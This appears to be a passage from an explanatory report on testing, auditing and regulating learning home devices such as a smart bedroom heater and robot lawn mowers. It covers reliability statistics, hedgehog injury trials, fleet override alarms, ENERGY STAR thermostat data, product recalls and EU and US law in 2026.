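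If a trial starts again after a fix, the heater may pass by chance even though the fix did not work. If none of the fixes had any effect, a heater that fails once in a million hours would have a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten trials. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a more cautious approach by Littlewood and Wright, who keep the failure and the earlier successes in the calculation and assume that the fix changed nothing.

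The calculation also treats an hour in one home as equal to an hour in another. About 690 homes would provide 3.0 million hours over a 26-week winter, but if the fault appears in only one home in 1,000, perhaps because of where the curtains hang, there is a 50% chance that none of the 690 has it. A trial in 10,000 homes would almost certainly include some with the fault, but it would reach 3.0 million hours in twelve and a half days, which might be too short to reveal it. The bug that shut down Nest thermostats took about two weeks to appear, so a trial of that length could have missed it.

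### Is one in a million good enough?

A million heaters that each failed once in a million hours would produce a failure every hour. Most would harm nobody, and ISO 21448 suggests estimating how many would by multiplying probabilities. Suppose that 5% of the occupants in these cold bedrooms cannot reach the dial, that nobody else notices in 20% of those cases, and that 1% of the people left in the cold come to serious harm. The rate of serious harm is then

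1/1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 1 in 10 billion hours

Across a million heaters, that is a little under one person a year.

Putze and colleagues criticise the standard's version of this calculation because it treats such probabilities as independent of the product. This matters for the heater because it is most likely to mistake an occupied room for an empty one when the person in it lies still, and people who can't reach the dial often lie still. If they make up half of these cases instead of 5%, the heaters would seriously harm about nine people a year. Bringing that back below one would require a failure rate of one in 10 million hours, and 30 million hours of testing.

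A manufacturer would struggle to run such a trial. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the road testing that cars need, including simulation and the use of earlier evidence. Several were promising, but all had gaps or other substantial drawbacks, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. For the heater, it would be cheaper to change the design so that it never lets the room fall below 12 °C in the first two days without movement. Engineers can test a fixed rule like that in a laboratory.

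### A trial in August

If the trial in the 10,000 homes runs in August, the heater will pass even if it is unplugged, because bedrooms seldom fall below 12 °C in summer. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives easy tests as one possible explanation for a run without failures.

An autumn trial is only slightly better. If the room could fall below 12 °C in 5% of its hours, only 150,000 of 3.0 million hours would test the device in those conditions. With no failures, the manufacturer could claim a failure rate below one in 50,000 for cold hours, a claim 20 times weaker than the one it needs for January.

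Evidence from one season can sometimes count towards another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has driven safely through the winter and will now be used in summer. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, and a few other assumptions hold, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off as more winter scenarios are added, because they don't remove the assessor's doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

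Heating a bedroom is harder in winter than in August, so nobody testing the heater in August could reasonably be 90% confident that later conditions will be no worse. The August hours may still reveal a dial that sticks or an app that crashes, but they should not count towards the cold-bedroom criterion.

A software update raises a similar question, because the hours came from a different version of the heater. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues include updates and retraining among the changes that make earlier evidence uncertain, but have not yet extended their method to cover them. A manufacturer could argue that a new translation of the app has no effect on heating, but it would need new evidence for a change to presence detection, which could affect heating.

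Learning in the home has the same effect without an update. Ten thousand heaters that begin a trial with identical software will end it with different schedules, and those schedules will keep changing after the sale. The most important limits should therefore depend on the guard, which does not learn, and the manufacturer should repeat the simulated winters whenever it changes the learning rule.

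### The mowers and the hedgehogs

Testers can only check for harms that someone has listed. Robot mowers sold in Europe had to meet safety rules, and their blades stop when something lifts the mower. But the rules included no test for hedgehogs, whose numbers are falling in several European countries. People who treated injured hedgehogs began to suspect that mowers were causing some of the cuts.

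Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, tested 18 models of robotic lawn mower on 70 hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centres. They ran each mower at hedgehogs of four sizes in three positions, for a total of 216 tests. They graded each result from 0 (the mower turned away without touching the animal) to 4 (the blades injured it).

No mower, including those with cameras or ultrasonic sensors, detected a hedgehog without touching it. None detected the youngest animals, which weighed under 200 g, although in 36 tests the mower passed over one without visibly injuring it. In 45 of the other 180 tests, the blades cut the hedgehog, with injuries ranging from small punctures to a partial decapitation.

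Injuries varied greatly by model. One Honda mower injured no hedgehogs in 12 tests, while another injured eight in nine tests. Mowers with fixed blades caused injuries in 54% of tests, compared with 14% for those with pivoting blades, which fold away when they hit something hard. The researchers could not estimate how often mowers meet hedgehogs in real gardens, and a live hedgehog might run away or curl up.

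To make later tests more realistic, the group observed how live hedgehogs react to a mower. *Facing Danger* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2023) describes tests in which 50 hedgehogs that were ready for release each faced an approaching mower with its blades removed. A helper stopped the mower half a metre away, or a metre away for the first ten animals. The hedgehogs reacted in seven ways and were generally more cautious the second time. The most common reaction was to stand still with the snout tucked in, which leaves a hedgehog in the mower's path.

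In *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) tested 19 mower models on dead hedgehogs weighing 250 to 600 g. One mower turned away before touching the animal, but drove over it when the researchers repeated the test. The risk of injury rose with the hedgehog's height up to about 7 cm and then fell.

In the later analysis, no feature of the mowers had a clear effect, including blade type. The 2021 analysis had treated repeated tests of the same mower as independent, which can make a difference between a few models look like an effect of their blades. The later analysis accounted for differences between models, but only two of the 19 mowers had fixed blades, so it is weak evidence that blade type doesn't matter.

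The group used these results to propose a standard test with two sizes of hedgehog dummy, one 7 cm tall and the other at least 10 cm. Each mower would approach each dummy 60 times (20 times in each of three positions) on a coconut mat that the European mower rules already recommend for other tests. A mower would earn a "safe for hedgehogs" label only if it never did more than nudge or flip the dummy, so a single result equivalent to an injury would fail it.

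The same statistics apply as for the heater. A mower that injured one hedgehog in 20 would complete all 120 runs without an injury only 0.2% of the time, but one that injured one in 100 would do so 30% of the time. If a million mowers of the second kind each met one hedgehog a year, they would injure 10,000. The test would therefore remove the worst models from sale or deny them a label, but a label would not guarantee that a mower was harmless.

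Rasmussen and colleagues offered to include mowers from different manufacturers, but by the end of 2023 only STIHL and Husqvarna had supplied any. The new models tested were generally less harmful than the earlier ones. The team hoped that CENELEC, the European standards body, would adopt its test, and identified the IEC working group responsible for robot mowers. At that point the dummy was still in development and the test needed validation.

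In the meantime, they advised owners to run mowers only in daylight and to check the lawn first. A manufacturer could help by shipping its mowers with night mowing switched off.

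## Auditing devices in use and acting on incidents

Some failures are too rare to show up in a trial and appear only after many people have bought the heater. The manufacturer can learn from them only if each heater records what it does and somebody looks at the records.

### The record of one decision

In the earlier example, a baby fell asleep at seven, and at half past seven the heater lowered its target because nothing was moving. Suppose a parent finds the room at 16 °C at a quarter past eight and complains. An auditor, who might be the manufacturer's own engineer, a regulator's investigator or an expert in a court case, has to work out why the heater let the room cool. This record would be enough:

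| What the heater records | Entry for 19:30 | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings and their age | Air at 20.0 °C, ten seconds old; last movement at 19:00 | Whether a sensor was wrong or out of date |
| Software and model version | Controller 4.2, presence model 17 | Whether an update changed the behaviour |
| Learned settings at that moment | Evening target 20 °C, bedtime 22:30 | Whether the heater had learned something wrong |
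| Commands from outside | None | Whether a person or a company asked for the change |
| Proposed action and reason | Lower the target to 16 °C: no movement for 30 minutes | Which rule the controller followed |
| Guard's decision | Allowed | Whether a limit applied |
| Current through the element | Zero from 19:30:02 | Whether the relay obeyed |
| Next override | Dial turned to 21 °C at 20:15 | How long it took someone to notice |

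This record suggests that the fault is in the specification. The sensor, relay and guard all worked, so every heater sold would do the same thing in the same conditions. If the heater had recorded no movement for three days in a room the family used every day, the auditor would suspect a failed sensor instead.

An engineer can check that a record is complete by replaying the decision. She installs the same software version on a test heater, feeds it the recorded inputs and sees whether it proposes the same action. If it doesn't, the record is missing something, such as the random number behind an experimental temperature change. To make replay possible, the manufacturer has to keep every version it has released. The heater also has to save its learned settings at the time of the decision, because they may have changed by the time anyone complains.

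The guard should record its own decisions and the current through the element, since a controller that has crashed can't record the crash.

### What to keep, and for how long

A heater that makes a decision every three minutes makes 480 a day. Storing each one in 200 bytes takes about 35 MB a year, which fits easily on a cheap memory chip.

Real collections are about as small. *What can connected thermostats tell us about American heating and cooling habits?* (Meier, Ueno and colleagues, 2019) describes a programme in which owners of ecobee thermostats donate their records to researchers. Every five minutes, each thermostat logs its setpoint, the temperature, the humidity, any movement and how long the heating or cooling ran. By mid-2018, about 50,000 thermostats had produced about a terabyte of records, or about 20 MB each.

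Privacy is a bigger constraint than storage. Meier and colleagues think the movement readings may be more accurate than diaries at showing when people are at home. Ecobee removes the donors' names, but researchers still receive the city, the floor area, the age of the house and the number of occupants, which could be enough to identify a home in a small town.

The bedroom heater can reduce the risk by keeping different records for different periods. It could overwrite the full record after 30 days, which would have left enough time to investigate the Nest bug that took two weeks to appear. It could keep records of guard interventions and faults for several years, because they are rare and show little about anyone's habits. These records also need a copy outside the heater in case of fire. Apart from these records, the manufacturer would receive only daily totals unless an occupant chose to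 send the full record after an incident.

Thirty days is too short to show that a heater is lowering the temperature by half a degree a year, so the heater should also record its average setpoint each month.

Deciding who may read the record is harder. The person who was cold may be a tenant, while the app account belongs to the landlord. A display on the heater would give the tenant access, but it would also let one partner check when the other came home. The display could show only the heater's actions for the past day, without the movement times, which would be enough to answer most complaints and would expose less. Someone who needs the full record would still have to ask the manufacturer, which would have to consider the other people in the home before releasing it.

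### An alarm for a thousand homes

To find a fault that affects many homes, the manufacturer has to watch the whole fleet. It can start by counting overrides. If each home averages 1.7 overrides a day, the rate in the Californian trial, the manufacturer should expect about 1,700 a day from 1,000 homes.

The simplest model of such a count is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events happen independently and at a constant average rate. Its standard deviation is the square root of its mean, here √1,700 or about 41. An alarm three standard deviations above the mean would go off above

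1,700 + 3 × 41.2 ≈ 1,824

If the model were right, chance alone would trigger this alarm about once in two years.

Real counts vary much more because people turn the dial several times in one evening, and because weather, weekends and price changes affect many homes at once. Differences between households would not cause the extra variation by themselves. If some homes average 0.2 overrides a day and others six, the total still follows the Poisson distribution as long as each home's rate stays constant and the overrides are independent.

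| What happens in the homes | Standard deviation of the daily total | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|
| Independent overrides at a constant rate | 41 | 1,824 |
| Overrides always come in threes | 71 | 1,914 |
| Shared conditions move the expected total up and down, with a standard deviation of 10% | 175 | 2,225 |

In the last case, the original alarm would go off on about one day in four, and the staff would soon ignore it. Raising the threshold to 2,225 would stop most false alarms but could hide a fault that increased overrides by a quarter. A bigger fleet doesn't solve this. With a million homes, the Poisson variation shrinks to less than 0.1% of the total, but a cold snap still moves the total by 10%.

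Comparing homes on the same day is better. The manufacturer can send an update to 500 homes, chosen at random, and leave the other 500 on the old version. Each half should produce about 850 overrides, and cold weather affects both about equally. Under the Poisson model, the difference has a standard deviation of 41, so an excess of 124 in the updated half, or about 15%, is a good reason to stop the release. If overrides come in threes, the excess has to reach about 25%.

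If the occupant of one freezing bedroom turns the dial eight times in an evening, the fleet total rises by less than 1%, which is too little to reveal the problem. A second alarm should therefore monitor each home separately. A home that averages 1.7 overrides a day would reach eight by chance on about one day in 2,600.

A fall in overrides can mislead the manufacturer even more. Suppose the heater suits 100 of the households so badly that they average five overrides a day each, and they all unplug it. The daily total falls from 1,700 to 1,200, and the average per home falls from 1.7 to about 1.3 among the remaining 900, so the product seems to have improved on both measures.

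The manufacturer should count the heaters that have stopped reporting and find out why. Meier and colleagues note that when a thermostat stops reporting, the likely explanation is a power cut, and that researchers have used these gaps to map outages. A power cut is probably the cause if the whole street stops reporting, but if one heater stops while its neighbours continue, someone may have unplugged it. Other people leave the heater plugged in but give up on overriding it and put on a jumper, so the manufacturer also needs to telephone a random sample of homes where overrides have fallen.

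### How ENERGY STAR uses data from homes

ENERGY STAR, the US government's voluntary label for efficient products, has used fleet data to certify internet-connected thermostats since 2017. A laboratory checks the device, for example that people can still change the target temperature and switch the heating off when the internet connection fails. The energy savings must be shown with at least 12 months of records from homes. The label excludes thermostats that switch mains voltage, so the bedroom heater could not earn it.

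The specification requires a thermostat to reduce heating time by at least 8% and cooling time by at least 10%, measured at the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the national average. The 20th percentile of reductions, below which a fifth of homes fall, must also be at least 4% for heating and 5% for cooling. Without this second requirement, a manufacturer could pass with large savings in some homes and none in many others.

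The company repeats the analysis every six months. ENERGY STAR's *Connected Thermostats Data Submission FAQs* describe the procedure:

1. The company lists all its thermostats in US homes and removes those with invalid data.
2. It divides the rest into five climate zones.
3. It draws 250 from each zone at random, using a *seed* supplied by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The seed is a number that makes the random generator produce the same list every time.
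4. It runs EPA's open-source software on the sample and submits summary statistics.

The seed stops a company from drawing samples until it finds a flattering one. But only someone with the company's full list can repeat the draw, and the companies insisted on keeping their customers' data. If a company wrongly removed homes with dissatisfied customers in the first step, the sample would be biased even though the draw itself was fair.

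The software compares each home's heating with a baseline based on that home's own data. It takes the home's winter *comfort temperature* to be the 90th percentile of its indoor temperatures, meaning the home is warmer than that only a tenth of the time. It then estimates how much longer the heating would have run if the home had stayed at that temperature day and night.

This baseline can give odd results, as a simplified version of the calculation shows. Suppose it is 0 °C outside and the bedroom spends 20 hours a day at 18 °C and four hours at 22 °C. Its comfort temperature is 22 °C. Staying at 22 °C all day would take 26.4 kWh, and the room uses 22.4 kWh, a saving of 15%. If the occupants shorten the warm period to two hours, the room is above 18 °C for less than a tenth of the day, so its comfort temperature drops to 18 °C. The room now uses 22.0 kWh, but staying at 18 °C would take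 21.6 kWh, so the saving becomes −2%. Averaging over 1,250 homes smooths out such jumps, but the score still measures how much the temperature varies, which is only one factor in a home's energy use.

ENERGY STAR puts the average saving from a smart thermostat at about 8% of heating and cooling bills, or $50 a year. The Californian trial found no significant saving, but it compared homes with smart thermostats to homes with ordinary ones, not to a constant-temperature baseline.

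The submissions are still a useful public check. *Long-term trends in connected thermostat performance* (Meier, Daken and Rainer, 2022) analysed four years of submissions from 13 companies. One company's air-conditioning times in the hot, humid zone fell by almost half between submissions and then almost tripled. The same company's figures for another zone showed no such jump, so the researchers suspected a data-processing error. They did not know which company it was and had no way to ask.

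Some companies' thermostats ran the heating or cooling up to 17% less than average. Meier and colleagues credit this largely to better control software, but note that the companies' customers may live in different kinds of homes. The required data would not show whether occupants were happy with the result, because they include temperatures, setpoints and run times but not overrides.

The ENERGY STAR programme still operates. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026), EPA has not worked on updating any of its specifications since early 2025, when news emerged of the agency's plans to eliminate the programme. Thermostats still have to meet version 1.0, which took effect in December 2016. The last draft listed in ENERGY STAR's *Smart Thermostats Specification Version 2* is from November 2024.

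Congress has continued to fund the programme, with at least $33 million for the 2026 financial year. In March, the Department of Energy (DOE) and EPA agreed that DOE would take over as lead agency (DOE and EPA, 2026). They finished a transition plan on 28 August, and EPA's *ENERGY STAR* page gives July 2027 as the date for completing the transfer. Utility Dive reports that DOE still has to recruit staff for the essential functions. Until it does, suspicious submissions may go unquestioned for some time.

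### One report of a heater turning itself on

In July 2024, Atomi recalled seven models of its smart heaters because they could turn on without user input. According to CPSC, the company had received one report of this and no reports of injuries. Shops had sold the heaters since October 2019.

If the bedroom heater's manufacturer receives the same report, it should first ask the owner to unplug the heater and keep it, then read the decision record. At least four causes are possible, and they need different remedies.

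| Possible cause | What the record would show | Reasonable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The learned schedule started the heater | A proposal to heat, with the scheduled time as its reason | A clearer display, or no automatic starts on portable heaters |
| Somebody used the app | A command, with the account and time | Remove that person's access, or block switching on from outside the home |
| A software fault | A proposal to heat with no schedule or command behind it | Disable automatic heating until a tested update is ready |
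| A stuck relay | Current through the element after an "off" command | Replacement or refund, because an update can't repair a relay |

The manufacturer can then search the fleet for the same pattern. If one owner complained and the search finds 40 heaters that show current after an "off" command, the other 39 owners either didn't notice or didn't complain. After the remedy, the manufacturer should repeat the search to check that the pattern has gone.

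The public notice for the Atomi heaters covers only part of this process. It lists the models, the shops, the dates of sale, the danger and the refund. It omits the cause, the date of the report, the software version and whether the company found the same fault in other heaters. The cause cannot be inferred from the refund, which would be appropriate for either a stuck relay or a software fault that Atomi could not correct remotely.

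One reason may be that this was a Fast Track recall. Under that procedure, a company that reports a problem and starts a recall within 20 working days can avoid a preliminary finding by CPSC staff that the product is a substantial hazard. The procedure gets dangerous products out of homes sooner, but the public learns less about what was wrong with them.

One report is weak evidence of how often the fault occurred, because nobody would report a heater that came on in an empty house and switched off again. If owners reported one in 50 occurrences, there would have been about 50. Recalling about 99,400 heaters was still reasonable, because the next one to come on might have had a curtain against it.

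To get the refund, owners had to cut the power cord and upload a photograph of it. That stops anyone from using or reselling the heaters, but owners probably then threw most of them away. A company that doesn't yet know the cause of an incident should collect some of the devices to examine, starting with the one in the incident report.

### Recall notices and incident databases

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI. Its entry on the Eight Sleep beds describes what happened and links to three reports, one of them a post by the chief executive. Unlike a recall notice, it has no model numbers, count of affected beds or instructions for owners.

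| | Atomi recall notice | Eight Sleep database entry |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | One report to the company | Two news articles and a post by the chief executive |
| Responsibility | Names the importer | Lists "alleged" developers and systems, including Amazon's cloud service |
| Scale | About 99,400 units in the US and 10,700 in Canada | Not given |
| Cause | Not given | A cloud outage, according to the reports |
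| Result for owners | A refund | None from the database itself |

The database also sorts incidents by type, and a program classified this one under "lack of capability or robustness", with AI as the main cause. That is debatable, because the learned temperature control had not made a bad decision. The owners lost control because the beds could not accept commands without a server. A researcher who used these labels to count AI failures would include an incident that ordinary software could have caused.

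The two kinds of source also miss different incidents. Journalists wrote about the beds because many failed on the same night and the story was funny. A heater that learns the wrong schedule in one bedroom will not make the news, and because nobody is hurt, it will not lead to a recall either. The AI Incident Database accepts unpublished cases as *variants* of an incident it already lists. This would help a second bed owner but not the first person with a new problem.

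### When an update changes the product

An update can repair a heater in a home that no engineer will visit, but it can also cause a new incident, as Nest's December 2015 update did. It may even change what the device is for. As calculated earlier, changing the weight on comfort could make every bedroom 1.5 °C colder without altering anything on the dial.

A manufacturer should therefore describe each update by its effect on the occupants, for example "The room may now be up to 1.5 °C below your setting." It should ask before changing the goal but need not ask before repairing the guard, since a heater with a known safety fault endangers the neighbours too. The heater should keep the previous version so that it can revert if the new one fails.

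Under the ENERGY STAR specification, updates need no new certification unless the company expects them to reduce savings or changes the principle behind those savings. The six-monthly data can show that the company's expectation was wrong, but only after a delay. An update released on 1 January would first affect the report due on 1 July, which would also include seven months of data from before the update.

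Manufacturers eventually stop supporting their devices. On 25 October 2025, Google stopped supporting the first two generations of the Nest Learning Thermostat, from 2011 and 2012, and a European model from 2014. Owners can still change the temperature and schedule on the thermostat itself, but they can no longer control it from the app, and it receives no more updates.

Those thermostats still heat and cool, so Google left them in a much better state than a bed that needs a server. But the loss depends on who uses the thermostat and how. The woman mentioned earlier began adjusting the temperature only when she had the Nest app. If she still had that thermostat in October 2025, she lost the control she had found easiest to use. Someone who used the app to check for frost in a weekend house lost a safety precaution.

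ENERGY STAR defines a connected thermostat as the device together with its online service. If the service ends, the thermostat is by that definition no longer the product that was certified, though its owner may notice only that an app has stopped working.

### What the law requires in December 2026

No single law requires the complete decision record described above. Six laws each cover part of it, and several take effect in stages.

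| Law | Household devices it reaches | Dates | What an occupant or auditor can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Robot mowers and motorised beds, but not ordinary appliances such as room heaters | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Authorities can request safety logs; occupants cannot |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk products | AI with a safety role in certain products that need an outside assessment, such as gas appliances | Apply from 2 August 2028 | Authorities will receive reports of serious incidents and can request logs |
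| EU Data Act | Connected devices of almost every kind | Applies since 12 September 2025; design rules cover products marketed after 12 September 2026 | Users can get the device's data and send it to an auditor |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Devices and software that connect to other devices or networks | Reporting since 11 September 2026; main duties from 11 December 2027 | Users receive security warnings; authorities receive incident reports |
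| EU Product Liability Directive | Almost all products, including software | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 | An injured person can ask a court to order disclosure |
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | Consumer products in general | In force | CPSC receives company reports; the public sees recall notices |

For an occupant in Europe, the Data Act is the most useful of these today. A user of a connected heater can request, free of charge, the data the manufacturer can readily obtain, and can have it sent to someone else, such as an independent engineer. The right covers readings, settings and the information needed to interpret them. It generally does not cover conclusions the manufacturer has drawn from them, so an occupant could get the record of the two evenings at 23 °C but perhaps not the heater's inference that she wanted 23 °C every night.

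A "user" under the Data Act is someone who owns the device, has a contractual right to use it or receives its online service. That can include a tenant, but not a visiting grandparent. A user's right to access the device's data does not help if the manufacturer never kept the data, and small manufacturers are largely exempt.

The Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring decision records. For machines that continue to learn, it requires data about safety decisions to be recorded and kept for a year. Logs of safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. National authorities can ask for these records to check that the machine complies, but an owner whose mower has injured a hedgehog cannot. The older Machinery Directive applies until 20 January 2027.

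On 8 July 2026 the European Union adopted amendments to the AI Act that postpone the high-risk rules for AI in products to 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. The rules for other high-risk uses, such as some biometric systems, will apply from 2 December 2027.

The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that AI has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so AI that serves only convenience or performance does not count. But AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, whatever its provider intended.

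A learned schedule could fall under that exception if its failure left an infant in a freezing room. Even so, the high-risk rules would probably not apply to the bedroom heater, because the general EU safety law for electrical appliances is not on the AI Act's list. A Wi-Fi connection brings the heater under radio law, which is on the list, but the amendments exclude products that need an outside assessment only because of risks such as radio interference. The high-risk rules are much more likely to apply to a gas boiler whose AI controls the flame.

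Robot mowers are machinery, which the amendments move out of the AI Act's main product rules. The amendments instead require the European Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, covering logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These must also apply by 2 August 2028.

Under the AI Act, manufacturers can keep selling a model without meeting the rules if it was on the market before they apply and its design does not change significantly. This gives them a reason to avoid large improvements to old models, or to describe a large update as a small one. An auditor should compare how the old and updated versions behave and not rely on the manufacturer's description.

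Since September, the Cyber Resilience Act has required a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a weakness in its heater to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and inform affected users. The same applies to severe security incidents. A bedroom that goes cold because of a bad learning rule does not have to be reported under these rules, because it is not a security problem. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and state its end date at the time of purchase. Where technically feasible, they will also have to provide security updates separately from new features, so an owner could accept a security fix without accepting a feature change that makes the bedroom colder.

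The Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, helps people the other laws leave out. A guest burned by the heater can claim compensation without having bought it or held an account. The court can consider the effects of what the heater learned after sale, and the manufacturer remains responsible for updates under its control. If the guest presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the heater was defective. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a household that only paid for wasted electricity would need another legal basis for a claim.

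In the United States, manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must tell CPSC within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A company that is unsure can investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. The law restricts what CPSC may publish from these reports, which is another reason recall notices contain so little. Occupants can file their own reports on SaferProducts.gov and read other people's. The reporting law does not entitle them to their heater's decision record, so to get it they have to persuade the manufacturer or go to court.
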